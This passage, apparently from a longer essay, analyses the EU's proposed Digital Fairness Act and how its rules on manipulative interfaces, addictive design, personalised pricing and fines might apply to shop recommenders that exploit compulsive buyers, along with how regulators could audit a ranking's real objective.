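The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It says the directive predates the "data and attention economy", and it would add rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and practices that maximise spending. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the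 term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The table is based on the article-by-article account in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and on Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. The last column is an interpretation, since no court has considered the text.

| Article | Main requirement | Could it reach a purchase objective? |
|---|---|---|
| 10, manipulative interfaces | Traders may not deceive or manipulate consumers through an online interface | Perhaps, if the ranking counts as part of how the interface operates |
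| 12, targeted advertising | No profiling-based ads that use sensitive data, such as health data, or target people the trader knows are minors | Only for advertising |
| 13, personalised pricing | No harmful profiling-based prices for people the trader knows are minors or vulnerable | Only for prices |
| 14, virtual currencies | Traders must show the real-money value of items; currencies are off by default for minors | No |
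| 17, addictive design | Users can turn off features that encourage compulsive use | Perhaps, if a recommender counts as a feature |

Article 10 is broader than a similar ban in the DSA, which applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that other consumer or data protection law covers. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would blacklist ten practices, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

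Several of the rules on spending concern games. Traders would have to disclose the odds of paid loot boxes, which are bundles of random game items, and could not sell them to anyone under 18. Adults could turn loot boxes off.

Article 17, the most relevant to compulsive buying, covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples in the EU text. The Commission's announcement gives the example of persistent prompts that encourage compulsive spending, according to *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (EUbusiness, 2026).

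A streak that rewards someone for opening a shopping app every day would fit this description well. A ranking that shows a compulsive buyer more and more flash sales fits less easily, because it has no obvious off switch and looks like any other row of products. If courts counted the recommender behind that ranking as a feature, shoppers could turn it off, but the shop would not have to change what it maximises for those who left it on.

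A company can't easily deny that it could "reasonably foresee" harm if its own experiments found that a ranking increased compulsive buying. A company that measured only sales might say it didn't know about the harm, but an authority could answer that a reasonable company would have checked. That answer would give shops a reason to measure more than sales.

The ban on harmful personalised pricing, by contrast, protects vulnerable adults only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that they are vulnerable, and traders don't have to collect extra data to find out. A shop that never looks for compulsive buyers may therefore have fewer duties than one that does. Even a shop that looks may not be certain enough for the ban to apply, since the detector in the earlier example was wrong for about 70% of the people it flagged.

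The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome its recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. This could help someone who shops compulsively after a bereavement. But a circumstance counts only if it is serious enough to impair the person's judgment, so a tired or lonely shopper late at night might not qualify.

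EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one. A shop that knows only that a customer often buys gadgets at two in the morning may not hold any health data, so Article 12 might not stop it from sending that customer advertisements at that hour.

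The Commission says consumers would also have "clear rights" when an AI agent buys things for them. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough here. The persuasive assistant in the book experiment shows why protecting shoppers is difficult, because much of its influence came from how it described the books, and it used no pop-up or timer that a shopper could have turned off.

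Benton (2026) explains in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* that the top fine, 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, depends on a separate enforcement reform that the Commission proposed on the same day. The reform would also let the Commission itself investigate the largest cross-border cases.

These fines might still not outweigh the gain. Suppose the shop in the earlier example shows everyone the pan, then switches its vulnerable shoppers to the gadget. Its average revenue rises from 2.00 to 2.35 per showing, so the switch brings in about 15% of its new revenue. A fine of 6% of annual turnover would cancel only about five months of that gain. A shop that expected to go unnoticed for a year or more could therefore profit from the switch, unless the authority also made it pay compensation.

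### Who should do the work

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the blacklist but argues that Article 17 leaves too much to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This weakens the claim that people would find opting in a nuisance, although the respondents are not a representative sample of consumers.

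Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to make the controls as annoying as cookie banners, until frustrated users blame the law. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Stroebele Romero (2026) has the same worry about one of the rules. A company might also argue that a manipulative feature is lawful because users can turn it off, although the proposal's general bans may still apply.

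The phone experiment gives some support to both sides. Most participants kept the limits they set, but they had guidance from the researchers, which a shop with a purchase objective has little reason to offer. If only one shopper in ten ever changes a default, an off switch would protect 5 of 50 vulnerable customers, while having the feature off by default would protect 45. Having it off by default would also inconvenience many people who use the feature without trouble.

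Some critics want outright bans. Six months before the proposal, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on the DSA, saw the new law as an opportunity to blacklist unacceptable addictive designs along with manipulative ones. A ban would spare users the work of protecting themselves, but legislators would need to define each banned design precisely, which is much easier for a spinning wheel than for a ranking.

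The think tank CERRE had warned in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) that strict rules could remove features that most people use responsibly, and could push vulnerable users towards less safe, unregulated services. It wants rules that vary with the risk to different users. For shops, this would favour measures such as removing flash sales from the recommendations shown to people with signs of harm. But to apply such measures, a shop would need the sensitive data that other parts of the proposal discourage it from collecting.

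Three retail trade associations, Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe, say the existing law is mostly good enough. They want authorities to enforce it better, especially against sellers outside the EU, before adding duties for shops that already comply. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they cite their own 2024 study, which found the existing rules on dark patterns "largely fit for purpose". They also say the public debate has focused on games, influencers and social media, although much of the burden of new rules would fall on retailers.

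The Temu case partly supports the retailers, because authorities used existing law to end forced games and pressure messages. But the authorities notified Temu of the problems in November 2024 and accepted its commitments only two years later. A blacklist could shorten such cases, because an authority would only have to prove that a company used a listed practice, not that the practice was unfair. The retailers' argument is weaker for recommender systems, because better enforcement of a ban on false low-stock claims would not regulate how a shop ranks its products.

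The Commission estimates that its measures could save consumers €13.7 billion a year. That figure covers all the measures and includes the value of lost time, so it does not show how much compulsive spending they would prevent.

### How a regulator could inspect an objective

A ban like China's Article 8 is hard to enforce unless outsiders can find out what a system maximises. The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) explains that a recommender balances several objectives and keeps learning from users' responses, so inspectors often can't reproduce a particular recommendation or explain it afterwards. A regulator could learn much more from the records of a million recommendations than from a single flash-sale offer.

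China and the EU already have a legal basis for asking companies about their algorithms. Under the Chinese rules, companies must keep network records and give inspectors technical help and data, and inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file a self-assessment of their algorithms, but this requirement may exclude many shops. In the EU, Article 40 of the DSA lets the Commission require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems.

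The regulator could start with the ranking formula and its weights, which show whether anything that happens after a sale affects the ranking. Shopee's published formula includes nothing of this kind. But the formula may not be enough, because even a model trained only on clicks may favour products with high sales, as in the Taobao test. The regulator would therefore also need to know how the company trained each model in the chain, and to see older versions of the weights, since some systems adjust them automatically.

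The company should not have to publish all this, because sellers who knew the exact weights could adjust their products and prices to climb the ranking. Confidential inspection seems better.

Logs let the regulator test what the formula does, provided they include each product's scores and the products that the system considered but did not show. The regulator could then recalculate the ranking with, for example, a penalty for returns, and see whose recommendations would change. It should check different groups of customers separately. A regulator that looked only at averages would approve the system that weights revenue and the buyer's gain equally, although that system shows the gadget to every vulnerable shopper.

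The company's experiments may be the most useful evidence, because they record what it chose when its goals conflicted. Suppose it adopts a ranking that raises revenue by 0.10 per showing and lowers the buyer's gain by 0.15. If it decided on those two numbers alone, it gave the buyer's gain a weight below 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.67. If it then rejects a ranking that would have raised the buyer's gain by 0.20 and lowered revenue by 0.05, the weight must be below 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which is too low to move even ordinary shoppers from the gadget to the pan.

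A single decision could have another explanation, such as the engineering work involved, so the regulator would need to examine many. It could then infer what the company is really maximising, even if the company's documents describe a different goal. Donnelly and colleagues similarly inferred from a retailer's rankings how much weight its algorithm gave to profit.

This calculation is possible only if the shop has measured the buyer's gain. Most published tests report sales and clicks, so the records might show the extra 0.10 in revenue but not the 0.15 that buyers lost. A regulator could require large shops to ask a random sample of buyers the delayed question after every major change to the ranking. The shops would also have to keep some customers on the old ranking long enough to compare the answers.
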